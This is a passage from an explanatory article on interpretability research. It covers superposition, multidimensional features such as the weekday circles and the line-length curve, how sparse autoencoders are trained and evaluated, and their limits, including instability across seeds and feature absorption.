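| After the ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |

The ReLU removes the negative interference, leaving a squared error of 2 × 0.31², or about 0.19. A model that stored two features at right angles and ignored the other three would have no error on the first two and an error of 1 on each of the others, for an average of 0.6. The trained model also learns a slightly negative $b$, which reduces the unwanted 0.31s, and slightly longer vectors, which make up for the amount $b$ subtracts from feature 1.

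The arrangement can fail badly when several features are active at once. If features 1 and 3 both have the value 1, the outputs for features 1, 2 and 3 are 0.19, 0.62 and 0.19, so the absent feature 2 gets a higher value than either of the features that are present. If all five are equally active, their vectors sum to zero and the features can't be recovered. But if each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only 2.3% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is active 50% of the time. When features are rare, the model benefits from storing each one, and the combinations it handles badly seldom occur.

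The pentagon also shows how polysemantic neurons could arise. Suppose feature 1 points along the first of the two dimensions. That dimension takes the value 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4, so someone who inspected only that dimension would find it responding to all five features.

The experiment shows that training can produce superposition, but the researchers supplied sparse features that outnumbered the model's dimensions, a condition the hypothesis assumes also holds in real networks. They wrote that it was "very unclear" what would generalise. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites evidence from a real model, Claude 3 Sonnet, from which researchers have extracted millions of features, far more than the model has dimensions. This supports superposition only if the model actually uses the extracted directions.

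### Room for many directions

The interference of 0.31 in two dimensions is large, but high-dimensional spaces have room for many more directions with much smaller overlaps. For example, we can build vectors with $d$ entries by setting each entry to $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$ with a coin toss. The dot product of two such vectors is a sum of $d$ terms, each equally likely to be $+1/d$ or $-1/d$. Most of these terms cancel, leaving a total of about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, which is 0.01 when $d$ is 10,000.

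Large overlaps are unlikely. The chance that one pair overlaps by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. Adding up this chance over all pairs shows that at least $e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$ directions can coexist with every overlap below $\varepsilon$. With 10,000 dimensions and a limit of 0.1, that is about 70 billion directions, with every pair within 6° of perpendicular. Doubling the number of dimensions squares the number of directions for the same limit.

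Small overlaps still add up when many features are active together. Garg and colleagues proved that a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough to read $m$ features with dot products when at most $k$ are active at once, and that nearly that many are needed. The required number of dimensions therefore grows slowly with the total number of features, but having ten times as many active at once could require about a hundred times as many dimensions.

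They also found that feature directions need not be close to perpendicular. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1), only 45° apart. Reading "cat" with (1, −1) and "happy" with (0, 1) recovers both exactly, because each reading vector is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. So the best vector for detecting a feature can differ from the vector that adds it.

### Circles for days and months

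Under superposition, each feature still has a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) looks for features that need more than one. It calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude together might not be irreducible because they could vary independently, and a set of dog breeds might not be because a dog has only one breed.

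The team searched GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions. In both models, they found the days of the week and the months of the year, each arranged in order around a circle. No single direction captures this layout. For example, if Monday is the rightmost point, Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal position.

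They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At the token for the day, they moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circles too but got only 8 of 49 weekday questions right, about as many as by guessing, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

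Even models that can do the task may not use the weekday or month circle to do the arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B works out what month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, and later converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The two findings are compatible if the circle records which day or month the question mentions and other components do the addition. The addition also uses circles, but these repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers rather than every 7 or 12.

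The calendar circles may come from the statistics of text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They prove that simple word embeddings trained on such a pattern arrange the months in a loop, with coordinates that are sines and cosines of the time of year. A circle can therefore form without modular arithmetic.

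### A curve for line length

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the curved shape has a clear use. In text wrapped to a fixed width, a model has to predict when a line will end, although it receives only tokens as input. Claude 3.5 Haiku does this by tracking the number of characters since the last line break.

When the team averaged the activations for each value of this count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe still predicted the count very well ($R^2$ = 0.985), so a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the count has a single direction. Replacing only the six-dimensional part of an activation with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

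If a model stored 150 counts along one direction, it would have to either use enormous vectors for the high counts or place neighbouring counts too close together to tell apart. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. Placing the counts along a curve in six dimensions keeps the vectors similar in length and neighbouring counts distinguishable, but it causes some interference. Vectors for nearby counts are similar, vectors for counts further apart have negative dot products, and vectors for counts even further apart have positive dot products again.

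The extra dimensions also help in the next step, when the model compares the count with the line width. The model represents the width along a similar curve, and the QK circuits of certain attention heads rotate one curve against the other so that they match when the count is slightly below the width. The heads then attend strongly to the previous line break, which signals that the end of the line is near. If the model represented each quantity in only one dimension, the same operation would multiply the two numbers, and the result would keep rising instead of peaking near the end of the line.

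### Methods that assume one direction per feature

Direction-based methods can still be useful when features form circles or curves. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) separates the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A circle violates the first claim but can satisfy the second. Each point on a circle of days of the week, such as Tuesday, still has its own direction, so a probe for Tuesday can work. Engels and colleagues keep the sum in the linear representation hypothesis but allow each term to have several dimensions.

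A list of directions omits how they are related. For example, a list of seven weekday directions doesn't show the order of the days. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the character count appeared as ten features, each active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. Together they reconstruct the curve that represents the count well, but Gurnee and colleagues describe the fragmentation as a "complexity tax" on the explanation. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that sparse autoencoders often break curves up less cleanly than this, into redundant features that are hard to interpret one at a time. They add that two dictionaries could divide the same curve in different places and look inconsistent even though they describe the same thing.

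Changing a model's behaviour by adding a single direction is also less reliable if it pushes the activation off the curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) proposes moving along the curve instead. But if a smooth curve is drawn through known points, the positions between them may not represent anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the weekday circle represents continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that clock times shifted the position by at most 6.3°, compared with at least 44° between neighbouring days, and that phrases such as "very rainy" had a similar effect. Moving halfway to the next day changed Llama-3.1-8B's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction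 outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Gaps are easy to find with weekdays because there are only seven, and the team left continuous concepts, such as colour, for later work. The character count is a stronger candidate for a real curve because ordinary text contains examples all along it.

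## How sparse autoencoders learn a dictionary of features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Engels and colleagues used to find the weekday circle, reconstruct each of a language model's activations from a few directions in a large dictionary. An SAE needs only activations, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of the feature it targets, so an SAE can find features that nobody thought to look for.

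If superposition is real, the dictionary needs more entries than the activations have dimensions, and an SAE can identify which entries are present only because few are active at once. Researchers usually call the entries features, but they may not match the features the model uses, so some papers call them latents instead.

### Encoding, decoding and training

Researchers first run the language model on a large body of text and save its activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. The SAE's encoder then computes a score for every dictionary entry from an activation $x$, and a non-linear function $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero:

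$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder adds up the directions of the surviving entries, each multiplied by its score:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary, and $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. Gradient descent adjusts both matrices and both offsets to reduce a loss. In the original design, $\sigma$ is the ReLU and the loss is

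$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term measures how badly the SAE reconstructs the activation. The second, the L1 penalty, discourages the SAE from using many features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ usually have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without using fewer features, by making every $f_i$ tiny and every column long.

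Suppose the activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three entries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each entry and keeps only the largest product.

| Activation | Three dot products | What the encoder keeps | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3, 0, 1.8 | 3 × entry 1 | (3, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 0, 2, 1.6 | 2 × entry 2 | (0, 2) | 0 |
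| (3, 4) | 3, 4, 5 | 5 × entry 3 | (3, 4) | 0 |
| (4, 1) | 4, 1, 3.2 | 4 × entry 1 | (4, 0) | 1 |

After the last row, a training step would turn entry 1 slightly towards (4, 1). Over billions of activations, such steps move the entries towards directions that are useful for many of them.

The third row shows why the sparsity term matters. The activation (3, 4) also equals 3 × entry 1 plus 4 × entry 2, so both descriptions have the same reconstruction error. The L1 penalty favors the one in the table because its scores add up to 5 instead of 7. Whether this shorter description is the true one depends on what the entries mean. If entry 1 is "tree" and entry 2 is "pavement", entry 3 may be just an abbreviation for a common pair.

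There are more exact ways to learn a dictionary than an SAE. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried several and chose the SAE partly because it can handle very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder works much like one of the model's own MLP layers, so the two should be about equally capable of extracting features.

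### Why the L1 penalty shrinks activations

Ideally, the loss would penalize the number of active features. But that number changes only when a feature turns on or off, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't use it. The L1 penalty has a usable gradient, but it penalizes the size of each activation as well as its presence.

In the example, entry 3 should have the value 5 on the activation (3, 4). With the L1 penalty, its best value $f$ is the one that minimises

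$$(5 - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

which is $5 - \lambda/2$. If $\lambda$ is 1, the result is 4.5, and the SAE rebuilds the activation as (2.7, 3.6). It has picked the right entry but made it too weak.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI measured how the sparsity penalty shrinks feature activations. They kept the dictionary and the choice of active features in trained SAEs fixed, then searched for the activation values that best reconstructed the input. In ReLU SAEs, these values were higher on average than the original ones, as expected if the penalty had shrunk the originals.

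Gao and colleagues' own alternative, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, so the loss is only the reconstruction error. When they searched for better values, the values did not systematically rise. Correcting the values in the ReLU SAEs closed only part of the gap to TopK, so shrinkage was not their only problem. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar result for a variant that removes shrinkage, where most of the improvement came from better directions.

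TopK uses the same number of features on every token, however simple or complicated the text, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably not ideal. BatchTopK fixes the average over a batch of tokens instead. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold $\theta_i$. If $z_i$ is the score before the non-linear function,

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

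To zero scores below 1, an ordinary ReLU has to subtract 1 from every score, which turns a 5 into a 4. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 also zeroes scores below 1 but leaves the 5 unchanged. The penalty is now $\lambda$ times the number of active features, and training uses an estimate in place of the missing slope at each threshold.

Matryoshka SAEs, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, change the loss in a different way. They put the dictionary in a fixed order and add up the reconstruction errors from several nested parts of it:

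$$\sum_{m \in \{m_1, m_2, \dots\}} \Big\| x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i \le m} f_i\, d_i \Big\|_2^2$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The Matryoshka loss trains the first features, such as the first thousand, to reconstruct the activation as well as possible without the rest. This encourages the SAE to put general features first and keep them general. The loss can be combined with TopK or JumpReLU.

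The newer variants reconstruct activations better. With about 32 active features in Pythia-160M, a small open model, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports 84% of the variance explained for ReLU and 90–91% for TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. But better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more meaningful features. A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible activation would reconstruct each one perfectly without explaining any of them.

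All these designs can waste dictionary entries, because some features stop activating early in training and never recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features could die this way. They reduced the problem by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

### Descriptions from top-activating passages

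Training produces numbered directions without names. The usual way to name one is to collect the passages on which it activates most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) did this in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* for 36,864 features of SmolLM2, a small open model. They processed 1.7 million sentences, kept the top 16 passages for each feature, marked the tokens on which it activated, and had GPT5-mini complete the sentence "This neuron captures...". One feature's description refers to keyboard keys and shortcuts. Another lists file extensions, abbreviations and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal", which looks more like a list of what the passages contain than a meaning they share.

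The passages that activate a feature most strongly can make it look more specific than it is. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature that responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in their data. When the feature's activation was above 5, 98% of the tokens were Arabic script, but when it was barely active, only 25% were. They therefore scored features on passages sampled from the whole range of activation.

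In an automated test, Claude wrote a description of a feature from examples, then used only that description to predict how strongly the feature would activate on each token of new text. The score was the correlation between predicted and true activations. In a second test, Claude used the description to judge whether the feature would make a given token more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

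For more abstract features, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used a simpler method in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. For each feature, they had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 passages fitted the proposed description. The strongest activations of a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" were nearly all on references to the bridge, while some weaker ones were on references to other bridges and tourist attractions.

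A description of a feature can score well and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored highly under an earlier prediction test because it covers every case where the feature is active, and the test gave too little weight to other uses of "stop", where the feature is inactive. They expected this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

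### Steering and reading the weights

Passages show when a feature is active but not what it does. To test its effect, researchers can add its direction $d$ to the residual stream $h$ while the model is generating text:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the developers of the Qwen models examined a case where a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. They ranked the features by activation, found a strongly active one for Chinese, and suppressed it, after which the answer stayed in English. Bricken and colleagues instead strengthened their Arabic feature, holding it at its highest observed value after the text "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", and the model continued in Arabic script instead of counting. These are hand-picked cases, and pushing strongly along a feature's direction may have effects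 that the feature never has at its normal strength.

Researchers can also study a feature from the weights alone, without any text. They can calculate its direct effect on each output token from its direction, as they do for an attention head or a neuron. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, also compared each feature's encoder weights with the token embeddings to see which input tokens would activate it. The tokens that one feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes most include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

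Liu and Deng checked these predictions by ablating features that promoted a coherent group of tokens. Ablating such a feature changed the score of its top token more than ablating another feature of matched size did in 88–100% of comparisons, depending on the layer and model. But only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed their test for coherence, which depends on thresholds they chose. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from almost none in the early layers to over half in the last. A feature that fails the test may still matter, for instance by changing which tokens the next layer's attention heads attend to. A list of promoted tokens cannot show such an effect, and a description based on passages can easily omit it.

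### From one layer to Claude and GPT-4

In the first landmark study, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately chose a small model, with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion of its MLP activations, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. A member of the team rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Anything that scored above 8 seemed quite interpretable, while a score of 0 meant that the rater could not guess what it represented.

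To test whether the structure came from the text rather than the model, the team shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE. Many of the new features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. A second model trained from a different random start also had an Arabic-script feature, and its activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original feature.

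In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested whether the method would work on a large model by applying it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs had been trained only on text. Others concerned deception, security flaws in code and biological weapons. The team warned against drawing strong conclusions from these features, since a model can represent lying without being inclined to lie.

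Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 in the same year. It was about half the size of the largest Claude dictionary but probably had more working features. About 65% of the 34 million Claude features were dead, leaving roughly 12 million, while only 7% of the GPT-4 features were dead, leaving about 15 million. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that many of the GPT-4 features still responded to mixtures of things.

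Later releases have covered more models and layers instead of building ever larger dictionaries. The first Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind (2024), contained over 400 SAEs for two Gemma 2 models, with more than 30 million features in total. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) combines JumpReLU with Matryoshka training. Qwen-Scope uses TopK with 50 or 100 active features. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a JumpReLU suite for chat versions of Qwen3 and use some of its features to steer models towards refusing requests. They said they would release the weights within months.

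| Source | Language models | Activations | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One-layer model | MLP neurons | 512 to 131,072 |
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, middle layer | 1 million, 4 million, 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | Residual stream, late layer | Up to 16 million |
| McDougall and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Three places in every layer | 16,000 to 1 million |
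| *Qwen-Scope*, 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream, every layer | 32,000 to 128,000 |
| He and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | Up to three places per layer | 16,000 and 65,000 (1.7B model) |

The million-feature dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 are the largest in these recent suites, and they exist only for the residual stream at four layers of each model.

### Atomic features

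Besides adding new features, a larger dictionary often replaces a smaller one's broad features with narrower ones, an effect researchers call feature splitting. Two SAEs of the same size can also learn different features if they start from different random seeds. This makes it doubtful that any dictionary lists the model's real features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, published in October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that a fixed set of features could exist despite this variation.

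One theorem assumes that the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly, with at most $K$ of $M$ features, or "atoms", active on any one text. If the texts cover the combinations of atoms richly enough, no other exact dictionary can describe every text with fewer active entries, and any dictionary with fewer than $M$ entries must sometimes use at least $2K$ of them at once. A sparse description, if one exists, therefore has few plausible alternatives, but the theorem does not show that real models have atoms.

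Real dictionaries are probably too small to contain every atom, and they rebuild activations only approximately. The authors' "recovery principle" covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts on which atom $i$ is active, with the commonest atom numbered 1. A dictionary of size $m$ that does nearly as well as possible will contain a close match for atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

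where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the dictionary's size. The sum is the combined frequency of all the atoms that would be left out if the dictionary held only the $m$ commonest. As $m$ grows, the sum shrinks and more atoms qualify, always starting with the commonest. Larger dictionaries should therefore recover a growing prefix of the list.

The example of trees and pavements shows roughly why. A small dictionary can save space by using one entry for the pair, but it then needs a second entry to cancel the pavement when describing a tree on its own. That takes as many entries as having "tree" and "pavement" separately, and describing a tree alone uses two entries instead of one. The argument fails if two atoms always appear together, so the theorem assumes that each sometimes appears without the other.

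The recovery guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary size $m$, so a dictionary a hundred times larger has only ten times as many guaranteed atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the guarantee covers.

The researchers tested the theory's three predictions on Gemini and Llama-based embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features.

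1. **Many features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one.** About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in all five larger dictionaries.
2. **Dictionaries trained on different text should share features that are common in both.** Between 26% and 59% of directions matched. For principal component analysis, a standard method that looks for the directions of greatest variation, the median was 1% and the maximum 15%.
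3. **A large enough dictionary should contain both broad features and their narrower versions.** The team used hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. At every level, the SAEs detected the categories best on average with 65,536 or 131,072 features.

The third prediction implies that a broad feature lost to splitting should eventually return, and the Gemini dictionaries contain an example. In the 512-feature dictionary, one feature detected at least 87% of the words in each of four groups, beginning with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". In the 2,048-feature dictionary, the nearest equivalent detected all the "ah" words but only 24–39% of the words in the other three groups, which now had their own features. In the 131,072-feature dictionary, a single feature again detected at least 93% of each group, alongside separate features for the four beginnings.

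One proposed explanation for this is the number of dictionary entries available to a family of related atoms, such as "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one entry, the dictionary learns a blend that is active for every pet. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no entry covers all pets. With three, it can represent each atom separately. These blends, called molecules, may also account for some polysemantic features. For example, one feature in a Gemini dictionary of 4,096 entries combined mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films.

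However, the larger dictionaries also had more active features per text, up to 128 compared with 32 in the smallest. When the researchers allowed the small dictionaries 128 as well, the "a" feature no longer disappeared. The splitting may therefore be due more to too strict a limit on active features than to dictionary size.

The tests support the claim that some directions are stable, but they don't establish that these are atoms. A match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, so two directions could match while 45° apart, which is still far closer than chance would produce in thousands of dimensions. The evidence for molecules also depends on treating the largest dictionary's features as atoms, and a still larger dictionary might split them again. An earlier study by fellows of MATS, a research mentoring programme, broke an "Einstein" feature into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous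 person" and concluded that SAE features are not atomic. On the new theory, "Einstein" could be a molecule that a larger dictionary with a suitable limit would separate.

Agreement between the two embedding models was weaker. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an earlier version of the work, had also predicted that different models would share features. In the October tests, about 11,000 (8%) of the 131,072 features in each of the largest dictionaries matched a feature in the other model with a correlation of at least 0.7. The authors have yet to test the theory on the residual stream, where most SAE research takes place.

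## How far sparse autoencoder features can be trusted

The atomic-features theory describes what a nearly ideal dictionary would contain. Researchers have to use the dictionary that training produces, so they need to know how much of the model it leaves out and whether its features mean what their labels suggest.

### What reconstruction leaves out

Researchers can measure what an SAE misses by running the language model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activation and seeing how much worse the predictions get. When Gao and colleagues did this with their 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

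Earlier papers had used a scale that gives higher scores, on which 0% is the loss with the activation set to zero and 100% is the loss of the intact model. The same SAE scores 98.2% on that scale. Setting the residual stream to zero ruins a model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

The size of the gap also depends on the layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 features on a 26-layer model. On the paper's test prompts, these dictionaries left 6% of the variance unexplained at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22. Researchers can preserve the model's output by adding the missing part back as an "error term", but that part of the computation remains unexplained.

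Larger dictionaries help only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 results in which the unexplained share of the variance never falls below about $0.27\,k^{-0.085}$, however large the dictionary, where $k$ is the number of active features. This floor is 20% with 32 active features and 18% with 128. It is an extrapolation, but leaving it out made the fit substantially worse. They suggested that activations may contain some unstructured noise.

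Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the part of each activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. They fitted a linear map from the activation to this error, and the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variation, depending on the SAE. This suggests that the SAE consistently leaves out certain directions, some of which a larger dictionary might learn.

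In the middle layers, the rest of the error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features was fixed. A new SAE trained only on this remainder reconstructed it poorly and learned less interpretable features. The remainder also worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

Repairing some of the damage to predictions takes little compute. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) changed the objective for the last 25 million training tokens so that the SAE also had to preserve the model's output probabilities. This closed 20–50% of the gap in loss. But results were mixed on SAEBench, a suite of eight tests that covers probing, absorption and targeted edits as well as reconstruction. The change therefore makes the SAE a better substitute for the activation, but doesn't reliably make its features more useful.

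Explained variance can also be a poor guide to how well an SAE preserves the model's predictions. *ReSAE* (2026) removes a linearly predictable part of the activations before training the SAEs. These SAEs explain less variance than ordinary ones but preserve predictions better when they replace several layers at once.

### Different seeds, different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much an SAE's features depend on its random starting weights. They trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then used an algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a feature in another to maximize total similarity, once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

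Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

Features found in only one of the two dictionaries were harder to interpret on average, but many had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. Its closest match in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. A single training run therefore misses some features that a researcher might want.

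Agreement between SAEs rose with longer training and fell as dictionaries grew. It was also higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs, although TopK SAEs reconstruct activations better. Some comparisons between public SAEs may overstate agreement because the SAEs share a seed. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection.

The unstable features may matter less than their number suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2. On average, a feature from one SAE had a match in 75% of the others. This isn't directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because this study used a different model and dictionary size and matched features only by their decoder directions. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in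 almost none, and the second group was smaller.

The team then tested how removing features affected reconstruction and next-token prediction. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, since unstable features are active less often, but removing the unstable ones still had much less effect. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

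Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs describe the same region of activation space in different ways, much as two pairs of directions can span the same plane. But the unstable features effectively spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for stable ones, so some overlap between runs is unsurprising. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise unstable directions in one SAE, and it worked about as well on another. This is better evidence, because it suggests that different runs produce unstable features in the same part of the space.

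The same paper also presents a way to make dictionaries more stable. The method pools features from several SAEs, removes near-duplicates, builds a new SAE from the features most likely to recur, and trains it briefly. The resulting SAE explained nearly as much variance as a standard one, but the method requires training several SAEs to produce one. Further training made some features less reproducible, so some unstable directions evidently help with reconstruction.

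More training data also improves stability, long after reconstruction has stopped improving much. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on 5 to 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. The table shows how many features had a close match in the 500-million-token run, under the strict standard Paulo and Belrose used.

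| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

After 25 million tokens, the SAEs preserved the model's predictions about as well as those trained on 500 million, but most of their features were still changing. Checking only reconstruction would have wrongly suggested that training was nearly finished.

### How a general feature goes silent

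Feature splitting is not always a problem. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a Gemma Scope SAE with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Anyone interested in both kinds of token can use both features.

"A is for Absorption" describes a more serious problem, feature absorption, in which a general feature seems intact but fails to activate in some cases where it should because a more specific feature activates instead.

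Suppose a model represents "starts with S" with the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" with (0, 1). The activation for "sun" is then (1, 0). The activation for "short" is (1, 1), because "short" also starts with S. Here are two dictionaries that reconstruct both words perfectly, up to rounding:

| Word | Dictionary A: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Dictionary B: (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| "sun", (1, 0) | 1 × first entry | 1 × first entry |
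| "short", (1, 1) | 1 × first entry + 1 × second entry | 1.41 × second entry |

A person would want dictionary A, because its first feature is active on every word that starts with S. But dictionary A needs two features for "short", with activations that add up to 2, while dictionary B needs only one, with an activation of 1.41, and leaves its "starts with S" feature inactive. Training for sparsity therefore favours B, whether it penalises the number of active features or the size of their activations.

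Dictionary B would be bad at representing "short" without "starts with S", but that combination never occurs. The atomic-features theorem excludes such cases by assumption.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small simulation with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature could occur only alongside a more general one, the SAE merged the general feature's direction into the specific feature's and stopped using the general feature when both occurred.

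The example of "short" comes from a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One of its features looked like a good detector of words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a feature for the word itself was active instead. The "short" feature pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main feature did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

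To check that this mattered to the model, the team asked it for the first letter of "short". Ablating the "short" feature had a much larger effect on the answer than ablating any other. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect. So the model was using this component to spell the word, and an experimenter who intervened only on the main "starts with S" feature would have missed it.

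Absorption appeared in every SAE the team tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary size or sparsity did not remove it. The standard measurement, as *Tree SAE* (2026) describes it, uses a linear probe to find the direction for a given first letter, picks the SAE features that best detect that letter, and counts the cases they miss. First letters are convenient because a program can label them perfectly. It is much harder to check whether a feature for deception fails to activate on one kind of deception, and the passages that activate the feature most strongly would not reveal that failure.

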